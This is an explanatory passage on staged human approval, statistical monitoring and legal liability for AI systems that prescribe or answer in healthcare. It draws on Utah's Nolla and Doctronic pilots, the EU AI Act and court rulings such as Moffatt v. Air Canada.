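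According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then prescribes by itself for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The 100 patients are enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If none of them receives a wrong prescription, the true rate could still be about 3%. An error that affects one patient in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients and a 5% chance among the first 600.

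Whether 100 clean cases justify ending advance approval depends on how much harm an error would do. If a physician's review costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, then at an error rate of 3%, advance review is worth the money only if an uncaught error does more than about $420 of harm on average. A poorly chosen acne cream may well do less harm than that, especially since patients check in weekly and can reach a clinician. For a blood thinner, 100 clean cases would be far too few to justify ending advance approval.

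Nolla also has evidence from before the launch. Its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. If physicians disagreed with 4% of the prescriptions in the pilot, the chance of seeing 100 in a row without a disagreement would be only about 2%. The state will therefore have to judge how serious the disagreements are, not just whether there are any.

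Doctronic's older trial shows how much such figures depend on how agreement is counted. Its AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of requests, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those renewals. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician approved in 97% of cases, which is a lenient count because a single approval was enough. Before the trial, Doctronic had claimed agreement above 99%, according to Axios, though perhaps for different kinds of cases.

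The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they could see the AI's decision, which may have influenced theirs. Utah has started an independent review.

Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases in its next phase. That sample can measure the error rate but will miss most errors, so it protects patients only if someone acts on the result.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the acne trial's stages depend on numbers of patients. A clinic that copies this design should make its stages depend on results as well. For example, it could approve the first 100 answers in advance, then check the next 500 on the same day, and move on only if no error was dangerous and the upper limit for the error rate is below the level that makes review worthwhile.

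Success with one use also shouldn't justify the next. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", where approval of one AI use quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone first intended. Nolla is already exploring birth control, and Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13. Neither birth control patients nor teenagers would resemble the adults with acne the company is now collecting data on.

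### Monitoring after launch

Once the assistant is in use, the clinic can grade a random sample of 50 answers each week. If the error rate stays at 4%, the sample will contain two errors on average, and five or more in only about one week in 20. The clinic could therefore investigate whenever a sample contains five or more errors.

If the true rate tripled to 12%, the sample would reach five errors in 73% of weeks, so the clinic would probably notice within two weeks. If the rate only doubled to 8%, the sample would reach five errors in 37% of weeks, and the clinic would have an 84% chance of noticing within four weeks. A sample this small can't reveal a change in rare, dangerous errors. For those, the clinic needs reports from nurses and patients, and a quick way to switch off one kind of answer.

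A low number of reported errors doesn't prove that few occurred, because people report only the errors they notice. About three months into Doctronic's trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request at that point, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone.

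Utah's other monitoring is more informative. Doctronic sends monthly reports and grades each disagreement between its AI and its clinicians by medical risk. All disagreements reported by then fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The state can require changes to the system.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after it launched, and in April 2026 called for its immediate suspension. The state then set up a joint working group with the board, and Nolla's pilot involved board members from the start. A clinic could avoid a similar dispute by agreeing on its stopping rules with doctors and nurses before launching the assistant.

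### Legal duties

A use must be lawful even when the cost calculation favours it. The European Union's AI Act sets specific requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override or stop them and staying aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a maximum error rate.

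These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, Europe's standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

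Whether the clinic's assistant is high-risk depends on its purpose. A tool that helps staff find a section of a document may not be high-risk, but one that recommends doses for individual patients could count as a medical device. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general AI system a high-risk purpose can take on the duties of a provider, even if it only wrote instructions and uploaded a file.

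Organisations that are ordinary users of AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Training may help nurses, but it can't replace measuring how often they catch errors, since planted errors misled even physicians who had completed 20 hours of training.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary guidance, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), advises organisations to verify sources and citations before launch and during use. It calls confidently stated false content "confabulation" and warns against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. An organisation following it would therefore not approve an assistant just because it answered ten questions well.

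### Who is liable for a false answer

Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page that explained the policy. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found negligent misrepresentation despite the link to the correct policy, and awarded damages of about C$650.

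A 2026 German case concerned people who had never used the AI. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to scams and subscription traps. The publishers argued that the summaries had mixed in information about unrelated companies, the same kind of error as quoting the wrong year's financial statement. On May 28, a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation (LG München I, 2026).

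The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so the legal protection for search engines and hosts did not apply. According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that the summaries use their own words and contain claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy.

Google replied that the "overwhelming majority" of its AI Overviews are accurate and announced an appeal, according to Security Management. Even if that is true, a low average error rate does not help a company that the summaries falsely connect with fraud. The case also shows why an operator needs a working complaints process. When the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, it answered that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form. On February 24, it asked for more information.

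The ruling is preliminary and covers false public statements about companies, so it doesn't settle who would be liable if a clinic's internal assistant stated a wrong dose. Mello points out that courts haven't yet worked out who is liable for errors by medical AI, mostly because few people have brought such claims.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. The ban on disclaimers affects the cost calculation because a company that could pass the harm on to patients would have a reason to use a low *H* and skip review that is worthwhile for everyone else.

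In Doctronic's trial, a company physician remains the listed prescriber even in the later phases, when the AI decides alone, according to Drug Topics (2026). Doctronic has reportedly accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes. The clinic should likewise name the person responsible for each kind of use, and give that person enough time and authority to stop it.

A state also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration, and whether only licensed humans may prescribe such treatments. A low error rate in the pilot would not settle either question.
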